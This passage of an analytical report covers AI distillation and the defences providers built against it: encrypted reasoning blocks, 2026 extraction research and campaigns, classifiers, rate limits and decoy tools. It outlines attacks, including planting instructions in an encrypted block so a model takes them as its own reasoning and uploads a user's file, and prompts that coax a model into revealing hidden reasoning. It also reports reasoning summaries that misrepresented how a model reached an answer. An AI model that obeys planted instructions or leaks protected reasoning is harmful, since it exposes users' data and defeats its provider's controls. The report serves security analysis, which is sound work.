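Exact traces kept their advantage after RL. The advantage shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits how much capability a copier can transfer.

The order reversed when the students could use only about 16,000 tokens. The student trained on summaries then scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after RL, and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. A student that has learned from long traces probably writes long ones too and runs out of tokens. Exact traces therefore seem to have taught the student to make use of a long attempt, which matters much more for finding security flaws than for solving a school mathematics problem.

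OpenAI has a commercial reason to welcome this result, and it plans further tests with other students and training methods. The larger limitation is that the student appears to have trained on unexpanded summaries. The figures don't include a student trained on expanded summaries, which a well-informed copier would use. They also don't include a student that had RL without distillation, so we can't tell from them what share of the benefit the summaries preserved. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries gained 29 points during RL, and some or even most of its final score may have come from RL alone.

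Anthropic also evaluated distillation, in section 5.1.1 of its August 2026 risk report. According to Javaheri and colleagues, that evaluation measured student models straight after distillation, with no RL. Such a measurement overstates the protection if RL closes the gap as it did in their mathematics tests, but it would have understated the protection on ExploitBench.

### Why the results differ

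The most obvious difference is that Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries, and OpenAI apparently did not. In the test on R1, students trained with expanded summaries scored between 4 and 12 points higher than those trained directly on the same answers and summaries. In the test on GPT-5.4 mini, training without expansion made the student much worse, while training with it improved the student. An advantage of eight or ten points for exact traces could therefore shrink considerably if OpenAI's copier had expanded the summaries.

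How much is concealed by hiding the reasoning also depends on the task. A good answer to a mathematics problem usually includes the derivation, so only the search for it is hidden. A working patch may be three lines long and reveal nothing about the many possible causes of the bug that the model ruled out first. An expander can invent plausible causes, but it cannot know which ones a strong model would have considered or how it would have tested them.

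Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to work on agents too, because an agent's intermediate outputs give a copier more information than a single answer would. The results of Kopiczko and colleagues support this. An agent that searches for a flaw has to open files and run programs, and a copier who sees those actions can infer part of the reasoning. How much of the reasoning remains hidden depends on how long the model reasons between actions.

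Evidence on programming from the other experiments is poor. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 13.1% to 9.8% even when it trained on R1's real traces, so that test is no use for judging summaries. The added reasoning hurt Llama on a set of short Python functions, where it scored 20.7% after training on expanded traces and 51.2% when its programming examples contained only the answer.

The student's size probably contributes too. A student with three billion weights may be too small to use the extra detail in a full trace, and so may learn equally well from an expanded one. A larger student, of the size that a company copying a frontier model would train, might benefit from that detail.

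The effect of the amount of RL is harder to judge. OpenAI calls its own RL "lightweight", and a longer run might have narrowed the gap between the two students. It might also have widened it, as on ExploitBench, if exact traces had given one student a better starting point on problems that the other almost never solved.

Finally, summaries vary in detail. In their open-model test, Javaheri and colleagues asked for summaries that included every step, which made expansion easy. The commercial summaries they used varied in length, with Claude's the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest, yet expansion worked for both of the models they could check. A short summary of a mathematical solution can still mention each important idea, but a summary of the same length would have to omit most of what an agent does over hours of work.

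Even if providers wrote vaguer summaries, a copier could still train a model on the answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. Leaving steps out of the proof would hinder a copier, but the researcher needs those steps just as much.

### An experiment that would decide between them

A decisive test would use one teacher, one set of tasks and one starting student, and vary only the training text. It needs four versions of the student: one with no distillation, and three trained on the original summaries, expanded summaries and exact traces respectively. Researchers would then give all four the same RL and measure their scores at intervals until the scores stop improving.

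Let $S_{\text{RL}}(n)$ be the score of the student without distillation after $n$ steps of RL, and $S_{\text{exp}}(n)$ and $S_{\text{full}}(n)$ the scores of those trained on expanded summaries and exact traces. The share of the benefit that the copier keeps is

$$R(n)=\frac{S_{\text{exp}}(n)-S_{\text{RL}}(n)}{S_{\text{full}}(n)-S_{\text{RL}}(n)}$$

If RL alone reaches 50%, exact traces lead to 60% and expanded summaries to 57%, then $R$ is 0.7, meaning that hiding the traces removed 30% of the benefit. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, $R$ will approach 1 as RL continues. If OpenAI's conclusion holds against a copier who expands the summaries, $R$ should level off well below 1.

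The denominator of $R$, the lead for exact traces, has to be large enough to measure. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of three or four points would leave $R$ almost undetermined. The researchers would need several thousand problems, or a task on which the teacher's exact traces improve the student's score much more.

They should also run the test on both mathematics and long security tasks, with a small and a large student. They should use several token budgets, because OpenAI's ranking depended on the budget. Outside researchers could do most of this with an open teacher that writes long traces. OpenAI is in the best position to run the test on a frontier model, because it already has the exact traces, the summaries and two of the four students. It would only have to add a student trained on expansions and one trained by RL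 alone.

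## Encrypted reasoning blocks and the extraction of hidden reasoning in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning from customers but send customers an encrypted copy of it. In the summer of 2026, outside researchers found a way to read these copies, and OpenAI detected thousands of accounts trying to do something similar.

### Why the reasoning goes back to the customer

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include all the context the model needs. Suppose an agent looking for a bug narrows the fault to one of three files and makes a tool call to read one of them. The developer's program then sends the file in a new request. If that request leaves out the earlier reasoning, it shows that the model called for this file, but not why, or which two files to try next. A bug at Anthropic once deleted the earlier reasoning at every turn,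 and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

A provider can store the reasoning instead of sending it back. With OpenAI's Responses API, OpenAI can keep the conversation, including the reasoning, and the developer sends an identifier for it. Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* that hiding the reasoning is the real purpose of the design. But storage costs money, and some customers don't allow the provider to keep any data after a request.

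For these customers, the provider returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which its server decrypts when the customer sends the block back with the next request.

### What the encryption protects

No provider had published its exact design by July 2026, but the blocks behave like a standard method called authenticated encryption. In simplified form, the provider uses a secret key $K$ and a fresh number $n$ to turn the reasoning $r$ into unreadable text $c$, then adds a tag $t$:

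$$c=\mathrm{Enc}_K(n,r),\qquad t=\mathrm{MAC}_K(n,c)$$

The block contains $n$, $c$ and $t$. Nobody can feasibly recover $r$ from it without the key. Changing even one character makes the tag invalid, so customers can't rewrite the reasoning, for example to make it show that the model has already agreed to a forbidden request. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) confirmed that tampering with the encrypted data always produced an error.

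Encryption doesn't hide how long the reasoning is. Green gave a model a secret and asked it to reason briefly if a particular bit was 0 and at length if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the size of the encrypted block and the response time each revealed the bit.

The tag also proves only that the provider made the block. It would still be valid if the customer sent the block back in a different conversation, unless the provider included information about the original conversation when calculating the tag.

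Finally, the model has to take the decrypted text as input to continue from it. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore depends partly on the model not repeating it in its output, which encryption cannot guarantee.

### Green's warning in May

Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks from a different conversation or a different customer's account. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the number then appeared in a new conversation in another account. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

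He couldn't use this to read hidden text reliably. If he had told the model to keep something private, it mostly did, even after he moved the block.

Green reported his results to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications, but might change its documentation to warn developers to be careful. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine, but he advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts before someone found a harmful use for them.

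### Reading the blocks at scale

In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that encrypted reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were generally not tied to the conversation, user or model they came from, which made it possible to recover the hidden text. Claude Fable 5 was a partial exception, because no other Claude model they tested could use its blocks.

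Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length in tokens with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. They gave each model 120 programming problems. The median ratio of recovered to reported tokens was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the traces were within 5% of the reported length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries. A model inventing plausible reasoning would be unlikely to match the reported lengths so often, though matching lengths don't prove that every word is right.

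The team then examined logs from 6,708 agent sessions that developers had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. The logs contained 315,320 encrypted blocks. In the text it recovered, the team found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that let a program use an online service).

Some of these items, including much of the personal data, came from tests with invented people. But real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens. The counts depend on how accurately a language model classified the items before the team deleted them.

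When users asked an agent to remove secrets such as passwords from a session log before publishing it, the agent often listed them in its reasoning first. The user then published a log that looked clean but contained an encrypted copy of the list.

On a broader count that includes other kinds of private information, real sessions contained 704 sensitive items, of which only 64 were missing from the visible conversation. Anyone reading the logs could already see about nine tenths of the items, so the flaw exposed much less new information than readers might infer from the headline totals. The overlap is also good evidence that the recovered text was genuine. The 64 hidden items are still a serious problem because users had no way to find them, so the only safe way to share such a log is to delete the blocks first.

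Panfilov and colleagues also showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a block and publish it as part of a session. A user who continued the session would send the block to the model without being able to read it, and the model would treat the instructions as its own earlier thinking. In one test, a user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and the model's script also uploaded the file to an outside server.

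The flaw let a copier recover exact traces cheaply, whereas trace inversion yields only approximations. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that recovering 10,000 long traces would cost about $720, on top of the cost of the original queries. A copier who took blocks from public logs would not have to pay for those queries, and the provider would see no suspicious traffic to its best model.

Panfilov and colleagues did not train a student model on the reasoning they recovered, so they don't show how much a copier would gain from it. OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries suggests the gain could be substantial on security tasks.

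### What the summaries had left out

The recovered text also let outsiders check the summaries that customers receive. Panfilov and colleagues found many that misrepresented the reasoning, though they don't say what share did.

One example is a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME competition. The summary describes Claude Opus 4.8 working through it step by step, applying the law of cosines and finding right-angled triangles. In the recovered reasoning, the model first identifies the problem as a known one and gives the answer, 60, and only then tries to derive it. A customer who read the summary would think the model had solved the problem from scratch, when it had probably recalled the answer.

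Some of the recovered GPT reasoning was hard to read, with missing words and broken grammar. This was more common in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. It fits Kambhampati's guess that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly because it was incoherent, although these are later models and the finding doesn't show what OpenAI's motives were in 2024.

### The July campaign

On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated attempt to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the dates:

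- **1 July:** OpenAI saw the first activity, at a low level.
- **24 and 25 July:** About 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern.
- **28 July:** The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI "fully disrupted" the operation.

The campaign began about a month after Green published his post, but there is no public evidence that the people behind it had read the post. OpenAI stopped them before outside researchers reported a similar flaw to the company in August.

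OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations. That is accurate but only partly reassuring, because they could try to extract the hidden text without doing any of those things.

The figure of 16,000 requests covers only the campaign's two busiest days, although the headline of Downing (2026), *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, gives it as the number made before OpenAI cut off access. It also counts attempts, as 日本時事新聞 points out, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. Even if all of them did, they would have produced only about 2% as many samples as DeepSeek used for R1's student models.

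The average user sent only four requests in those two days. A limit on requests per account would not have caught this, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts.

OpenAI said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it did not know whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but had received no reply when the article appeared.

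The accusation is plausible, since Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of trying to extract Claude's reasoning. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US agencies also documented attempts to extract reasoning in their September advisory, and described attackers automatically switching to a new access route whenever a provider blocked one. But these other accusations can't replace evidence about this campaign.

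When Panfilov and colleagues started Moonshot's Kimi-K3 off with a few words of Claude's recovered reasoning, it reasoned and answered in a style much closer to Claude's. This suggests that Kimi-K3 had learned from Claude's text in some form. It doesn't show that Moonshot obtained hidden traces, and it isn't evidence about who attacked OpenAI.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

All three providers acknowledged the report by Panfilov and colleagues, and by August the published attacks no longer worked. The main repair is to include the context in the tag:

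$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_K(n,c,h),\qquad h=H(\text{user},\ \text{model},\ m_1,\dots,m_k)$$

Here $m_1,\dots,m_k$ are the messages before the reasoning, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. When the block comes back, the server recalculates $h$ from the conversation it has received. If the user, the model or any earlier message is different, the tag doesn't match and the server won't use the block. This is the fullest version of Panfilov and colleagues' proposal, and a provider can include only some of these details.

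In GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties reasoning to the messages before it. If a developer edits one of those messages, the API drops all the reasoning after it. OpenAI also prevents older models with weaker protection from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

Tying a block to its conversation doesn't stop the model from revealing the reasoning within that conversation. OpenAI therefore trains its models, using past successful attacks as examples, to refuse requests for their reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks incoming requests for extraction attempts, and another checks outputs for leaked reasoning. As O'Shei explains, the output check also covers what the model sends to outside tools. Otherwise a model could put its reasoning into a search query without any of it appearing in the answer.

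In October, the security firm Xint described a separate flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper. Any rule that ties reasoning to its conversation history is hard to apply to compaction, which has to change the history and keep the reasoning usable.

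### How well the repairs work

OpenAI tested its defences using six AI models as attackers. The attackers could change tactics in response to the target's behaviour, but had only the information available to an outside user. The table gives the average success rate, as reported by 日本時事新聞.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
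| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If these rates applied to each of the 16,000 requests in July, the older defences would have let through about 8,600 traces and the new ones about 32. A copier who wanted 10,000 traces would need roughly five million attempts against the new defences, which would be expensive, and hard to hide even across thousands of accounts.

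That calculation assumes every attempt has the same small chance of succeeding. A real copier would look for a technique that works and then repeat it, so an average over many attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The attackers were also AI models, and a skilled team with a few months might find something they missed.

Both the model and its defences changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show which repair made the difference. OpenAI ran the test itself. It did not publish how often the new defences block legitimate requests, and a provider could reach 0.2% by refusing far too many of them.

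The 54.0% success rate in recovering earlier reasoning against GPT-6 Astra's original defences is worrying in itself, because the model came out in September, after the attacks published by Panfilov and colleagues had stopped working. Fixing the known flaw had not been enough. Panfilov and colleagues had predicted a lasting problem of this kind, calling encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden" because the model must always be able to read it.

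Anthropic announced its own fixes on 12 October, including a two-stage classifier. It said that the reasoning extracted through its platform had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, or more. This figure comes from real traffic rather than a simulated attack, but it includes only the extraction Anthropic can detect.

### What the repairs cost developers

A long session is expensive because the model processes all of it at every step, so developers often shorten the conversation, for example by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting a long tool result down to the useful lines. With GPT-6.2, either edit makes the API drop the reasoning that follows, as does changing the settings partway through. OpenAI's documentation warns that the model then has to think again, which uses more tokens, takes longer and can make the answers worse.

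Under this rule, the most natural way to save money, shortening old material, loses the most reasoning. Suppose an agent has taken 30 steps, and the developer shortens a 5,000-line log from step 3 that is no longer needed. The model loses its reasoning from almost the entire session. Shortening something from step 29 would lose very little reasoning, but the agent is most likely to need recent material.

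OpenAI recommends that developers only add to a conversation, never rewrite it. If they need to shorten it, they can use OpenAI's own compaction feature, which preserves the later reasoning. Compaction works, but it gives developers less control over what stays in the model's context and makes it harder to use one program with several providers.

Panfilov and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Providers could keep all reasoning on their servers and give customers only a random identifier, which would leave no block to steal. However, they would have to store far more data, and customers who forbid storage could not use the service in this form. Providers could also delete the reasoning after every turn, which some already offer as an option. This suits short questions better than long tasks, where the agent would have to work out its plan again each turn.

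False alarms are another cost. Anthropic says that its new checks wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which is a low rate for someone asking single questions. But an agent may make hundreds of requests to finish one task. At a rate of 0.1%, and if each request carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 requests would be

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 18\%$$

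The true figure could be much lower, since 0.1% is an upper limit and false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Developers doing that work would have more of their tasks interrupted, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests too.

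## Limits on access and different treatment of suspected copiers

Even if a provider hides its model's reasoning perfectly, a paying copier still gets everything else that customers get: the answers, the summaries, an agent's actions, and the grades a model gives to other models' work. Providers therefore also restrict who can open an account, how much each account can ask and which features it can use. Some also treat an account differently once they suspect it of copying.

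### Terms of use

The easiest measure is a rule against copying. OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, they bar customers who are building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using those models or their outputs to produce training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. They also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. The bans apply to people who do the work for someone else, even if they never train a model themselves, so a company that collects outputs and sells them also breaks the rules.

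A rule can cover uses that technical defences miss, such as having one model grade another's answers. But it stops only those who obey it or whom a court can reach. A Californian start-up with investors and lawyers will probably comply, but a company that already opens accounts under false names won't. Honest users also have to work out what the rule forbids. For instance, a researcher who has GPT grade her own small model's answers must decide whether that model counts as a substitute.

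The rule may also be hard to enforce in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law if distillation happens as the developers describe. It adds that "the concept has no limiting principle" if every breach of a company's terms counts as theft. LawAI thinks false identities and other ways of getting around access limits raise a more serious legal question and could support a civil or criminal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

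This gives identity checks and regional bans a second use. A copier has to lie to get past them, and the lie may be easier to prosecute than the copying. Congress may also change the law. According to CNAS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill in April 2026 that would direct the government to identify and punish this kind of extraction. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the government sanction foreign actors for it.

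### Regional bans and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies elsewhere. The ban keeps out individuals and small firms that won't make the effort to evade it, most of whom presumably don't want to copy Claude.

Limits on access did not keep out the three companies that Anthropic accused in February of copying Claude. Anthropic says they bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated ones from its other customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

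Identity checks make each false account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, the routes people exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts. But students and new companies are also the honest customers least likely to have the right documents, and a reseller can pay somebody who has them.

OpenAI now requires advance approval for resellers, meaning businesses that let their own customers connect directly to its models. Businesses that only build the models into a feature of their own app do not need approval. This should make it harder to resell access openly, though an unapproved reseller can still pose as an ordinary software company.

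A developer's checks also miss customers who use its models through another company. CNAS describes four kinds of evidence that can expose a copier: the content of the prompts, the identity behind the account, the network the requests come from, and the account's behaviour over time. A developer can see almost all of this on its own service. But someone who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends requests to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through one connection, add another layer between the developer and the user.

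A copier can split its work between OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that each company sees only part of it. Legal and privacy requirements also limit how much live evidence developers can share with one another, according to CNAS. Loosening those requirements would help catch copiers, but a hospital or a bank may have chosen the cloud service because it promised privacy.

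### The arithmetic of a rate limit

A rate limit caps how much one account can ask in a given time. This restricts the copier's query budget, a term Libon and colleagues use in testing antidistillation sampling. A copier can get around the limit by using more accounts.

Suppose a copier wants $N$ replies within $T$ days, and the provider allows each account $c$ requests a day. The number of accounts it needs is

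$$A=\frac{N}{c\,T}$$

rounded up. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train R1's students. The table shows how many accounts a copier would need to collect that many replies in 30 days. The last column is a rough guess.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed | Honest users who would reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 | Companies running several agents |
| 100 | 267 | A programmer whose agent makes hundreds of requests per task |
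| 20 | 1,334 | Someone who consults a chatbot throughout the working day |
| 5 | 5,334 | Most people who use it daily |
| 1 | 26,667 | Nearly everyone |

A cap of 100 requests per account per day would interrupt many programmers during their first task of the day, while the copier would need only 267 accounts to collect the dataset in a month. The network of 20,000 accounts could collect it in the same time with an average of 1.3 requests per account per day. To slow the network down, the provider would have to limit every customer to one request a day.

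Real campaigns do seem to spread their work across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from about 24,000 accounts, so each account averaged fewer than 700 in total, which is less than many honest customers use.

Rate limits become much more useful when the provider also closes suspicious accounts quickly. If each account lasts $L$ days, the copier gets $cL$ replies from it and needs $N/(cL)$ accounts. Suppose the cap is a generous 1,000 replies a day, with an hourly limit so that nobody can use the whole allowance at once. An account that lasts two hours yields about 83 replies, so the copier needs 9,600 accounts instead of 27. If accounts last a week, the copier needs 115.

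Identity checks multiply the effect by making each false account more expensive. If a convincing false account costs $20, a copier would pay $540 for 27 accounts and $192,000 for 9,600. This combination raises the copier's costs without lowering anyone's allowance, but it depends on the provider recognising copiers quickly and rarely mistaking honest customers for them.

### Charging suspicious users in computing time

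Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a gentler penalty in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). The idea came from research on models such as image classifiers, before companies sold access to today's chatbots. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read the model's prediction. In a typical puzzle, the computer looks for a number that, when a hash function scrambles it with the query, gives a binary result starting with $d$ zeros. The only known way to find one is to keep guessing, which takes $2^d$ tries on average, but the provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

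The provider sets the difficulty of a user's computing task by estimating how much the user's queries reveal about the model. Dziedzic and colleagues measured this with tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output reveals about the data used to produce it. Ordinary queries tend to reveal less than a copier's. The method increased computing effort by up to 100 times for a copier and up to two times for an ordinary user.

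This approach doesn't require the provider to decide which users are copying its model. An honest user whose queries look suspicious waits a little longer but still gets the full answer.

It would be hard to apply to a language model, because a copier's individual questions can look normal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If the provider measures each account separately, a copier can keep each one below the level that triggers difficult puzzles. The companies accused of distillation also have far more computing power than a student with an old laptop, so the same puzzle would burden the student more.

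### Features removed from the interface

If a provider removes a feature from its interface for all users, a copier can't regain it by using more accounts, even 20,000 of them.

Token probabilities are the best-known case. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that they could be used to recover part of a model's weights. A model's last layer multiplies its internal state $a$, a list of $h$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ to produce the scores for all tokens:

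$$z=Wa$$

Every list of scores is computed from only $h$ numbers, so all the lists lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions, even though the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects more than $h$ lists can normally find $h$ by counting how many are linearly independent. They can also recover $W$ from the same data, up to an unknown choice of coordinates.

The services returned probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but they let users raise the score of any token. Researchers could therefore push each token into the visible list and work out its original score. They recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models this way for under $20.

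Libon and colleagues report that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. The attack of Carlini and colleagues extracts one layer, which can't solve problems by itself, so it is not distillation. But the experiments of Fang and colleagues showed that the probabilities are also good training material. Restricting them takes away a convenient way for honest developers to check how sure the model is, for example to send doubtful cases to a person.

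Anthropic has also removed prefill, which lets users write the start of the model's reply. In tests by Libon and colleagues, using prefill weakened antidistillation sampling. They report that Anthropic dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it. But prefill can also help people get around a model's safety training, so preventing distillation may not have been Anthropic's main reason for removing it.

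Developers had ordinary uses for prefill, such as getting data in a fixed format. A program could begin the reply with an opening bracket, and the model would usually continue in that format. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt instead, but that is less direct. A provider could restore either feature for verified customers, but the protection would then depend on identity checks again.

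### Decoy tools in Claude Code

The Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026 contained another defence besides summarising the reasoning between tool calls. Libon and colleagues, citing Kim's analysis of the leak, report that Anthropic's server silently adds definitions of fake tools to the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's request. This defence applies to sessions in Anthropic's own command-line program.

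A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a description of what it does and a list of the inputs it needs. Suppose one of the decoys is a tool for searching an archive that doesn't exist. A copier who trains a student on sessions containing the decoy may end up with an agent that tries to search the archive and fails.

The harm from decoy tools depends on what the copier records. If Claude never uses the decoy and the copier saves only Claude's replies and real actions, the training data will hardly change. Since the leak, any copier could know about the decoys, and one who does can delete every mention of a tool that their own program did not supply. Copiers who connect to Claude through other software would avoid this version of the defence.

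The code is evidence that Anthropic built the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism ran or whether it made any student model worse. In February, Anthropic had said it was developing "Product, API and model-level safeguards" to make its outputs less useful for distillation, but it didn't name any. When it gave a fuller account in October, it wrote mainly about protecting reasoning and closing accounts.

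The decoys went into a whole class of sessions, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style steering is meant only for flagged accounts. Both work in secret, which has some advantages over a ban. A banned copier learns at once that the provider has noticed it and can study what gave it away, while one that receives spoiled data may keep paying for it. But a customer who is secretly given worse answers by mistake doesn't know there is anything to appeal, as they would if they had lost their account.

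### Anthropic's results in October

Anthropic's more recent measures are mostly open ones. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that its new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, written for a Chinese financial news site, describes in detail how these methods work.

The first set of measures controls access to the reasoning:

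- API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.
- Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The first rule's cut-off date uses an account's age as a rough substitute for evidence about its owner. A network that keeps replacing banned accounts will soon be using mostly new ones, while established customers have more time to adapt their software. Resellers will probably pay more for old accounts as a result.

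Anthropic's two-stage classifier has caught prompts that ask Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. It wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. 许 reports that the classifier is approaching the standard of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons.

Finally, Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September, it also resumed charging customers for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If a copier succeeds once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs the same, it now pays 100 times the normal price for each success. An average honest customer's bill would rise by at most about 0.1%. Charging for blocked requests has much the same effect as calibrated proof of work, except that the provider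 receives money and nobody wastes electricity on puzzles.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they were first used in an attack. The typical lifetime of these accounts would be more informative than the fastest bans, because the number of accounts a copier needs depends on how long most of them last.

The headline figure measures only one kind of data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's more exact description of what fell, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". A copier who gives up on the reasoning and collects answers, actions or grades could still gather as much as before.

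Anthropic's evaluation suggests how much such a copier would lose. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The share of the gain lost by withholding the full traces depends on the student's score before distillation, which the evaluation does not give. It would be 42% if the student had started at 60%, and 83% if it had started at 70%. Either way, the copier would still have a fairly capable programming model.

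Collecting the same amount of data would also take ten times as long after a 99% reduction as after a 90% reduction. Suppose that distillers had been extracting 10 billion reasoning tokens a month. They could match Epoch AI's estimate of the number of tokens in R1's fine-tuning dataset in about 19 days. After a 90% reduction, this would take just over six months, which would be an inconvenience for a well-funded company. After a 99% reduction, it would take more than five years, and the data would be worthless by then.

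The estimate leaves out extraction that Anthropic can't recognise. If visible extraction fell from 1,000 units to 10 while copiers took another 90 by an undetected method, the true reduction would be 90%, not 99%. This matters because defences that block known methods encourage copiers to look for new ones.

### Who pays for enforcement

Anthropic wrongly blocks some requests, and it acknowledges that some developers have had to update their software. It has also given up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing to sell distillers trillions of tokens. Lambert estimated that all the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Either demand from copiers has grown a great deal since then, or Anthropic has become much better at recognising it.

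CNAS and Anthropic disagree about whether developers have good reason to make this sacrifice. CNAS argues that they have a strong incentive to, because helping a competitor costs them more than the competitor pays them. Anthropic says that the industry's incentives often discourage it, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

Anthropic's view seems more realistic for a company acting alone. The company loses revenue immediately, while a copier it turns away can go to a rival with weaker defences and still build a competitive model. CNAS itself points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. One badly protected frontier model could therefore undo much of the benefit of other companies' defences. Anthropic says it published its methods partly to persuade other developers, platforms and hosting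 companies to adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's enforcement figures

OpenAI said on 20 November that it checks individual requests and also looks for similarities between requests and between accounts that suggest a common operator. When it decides that a group has broken the rules, it acts against all the group's accounts together. According to 日本時事新聞, these actions affect between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer. OpenAI also shares clues about the copiers' methods with other AI companies.

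新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes the aim as leaving copiers with less material and making it slower and more expensive to collect. By this standard, a defence can succeed even if some copying continues.

Closing a whole group of accounts makes sense against a network that replaces its accounts one at a time, or one that spreads its requests as thinly as the July campaign did. But an honest customer can appear connected to a copier. Two start-ups may work in the same building, use the same internet connection and send similar requests because they copied the same example program. If one belongs to a copier and OpenAI links the two by mistake, the honest one could lose its account.

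The number of closures doesn't show how well the policy works. If copiers open 10,000 accounts a week and each survives for one day, about 1,400 are active at any time. If each survives for four weeks, 40,000 are active. OpenAI would eventually close 10,000 accounts a week in both cases. A higher weekly total could mean that detection has improved or that copiers are opening more accounts.

Anthropic's estimate of extracted tokens is a better measure for this purpose, despite its gaps, because it concerns what copiers obtain. OpenAI could publish a similar estimate, or report how many replies a typical account receives before it is closed.

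OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences. It also advises them to agree on enforcement standards with their partners. Otherwise, a copier that loses its OpenAI accounts could keep using the same models through a cloud provider that has seen only a small part of the campaign.

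## Protection gained and cost to legitimate users

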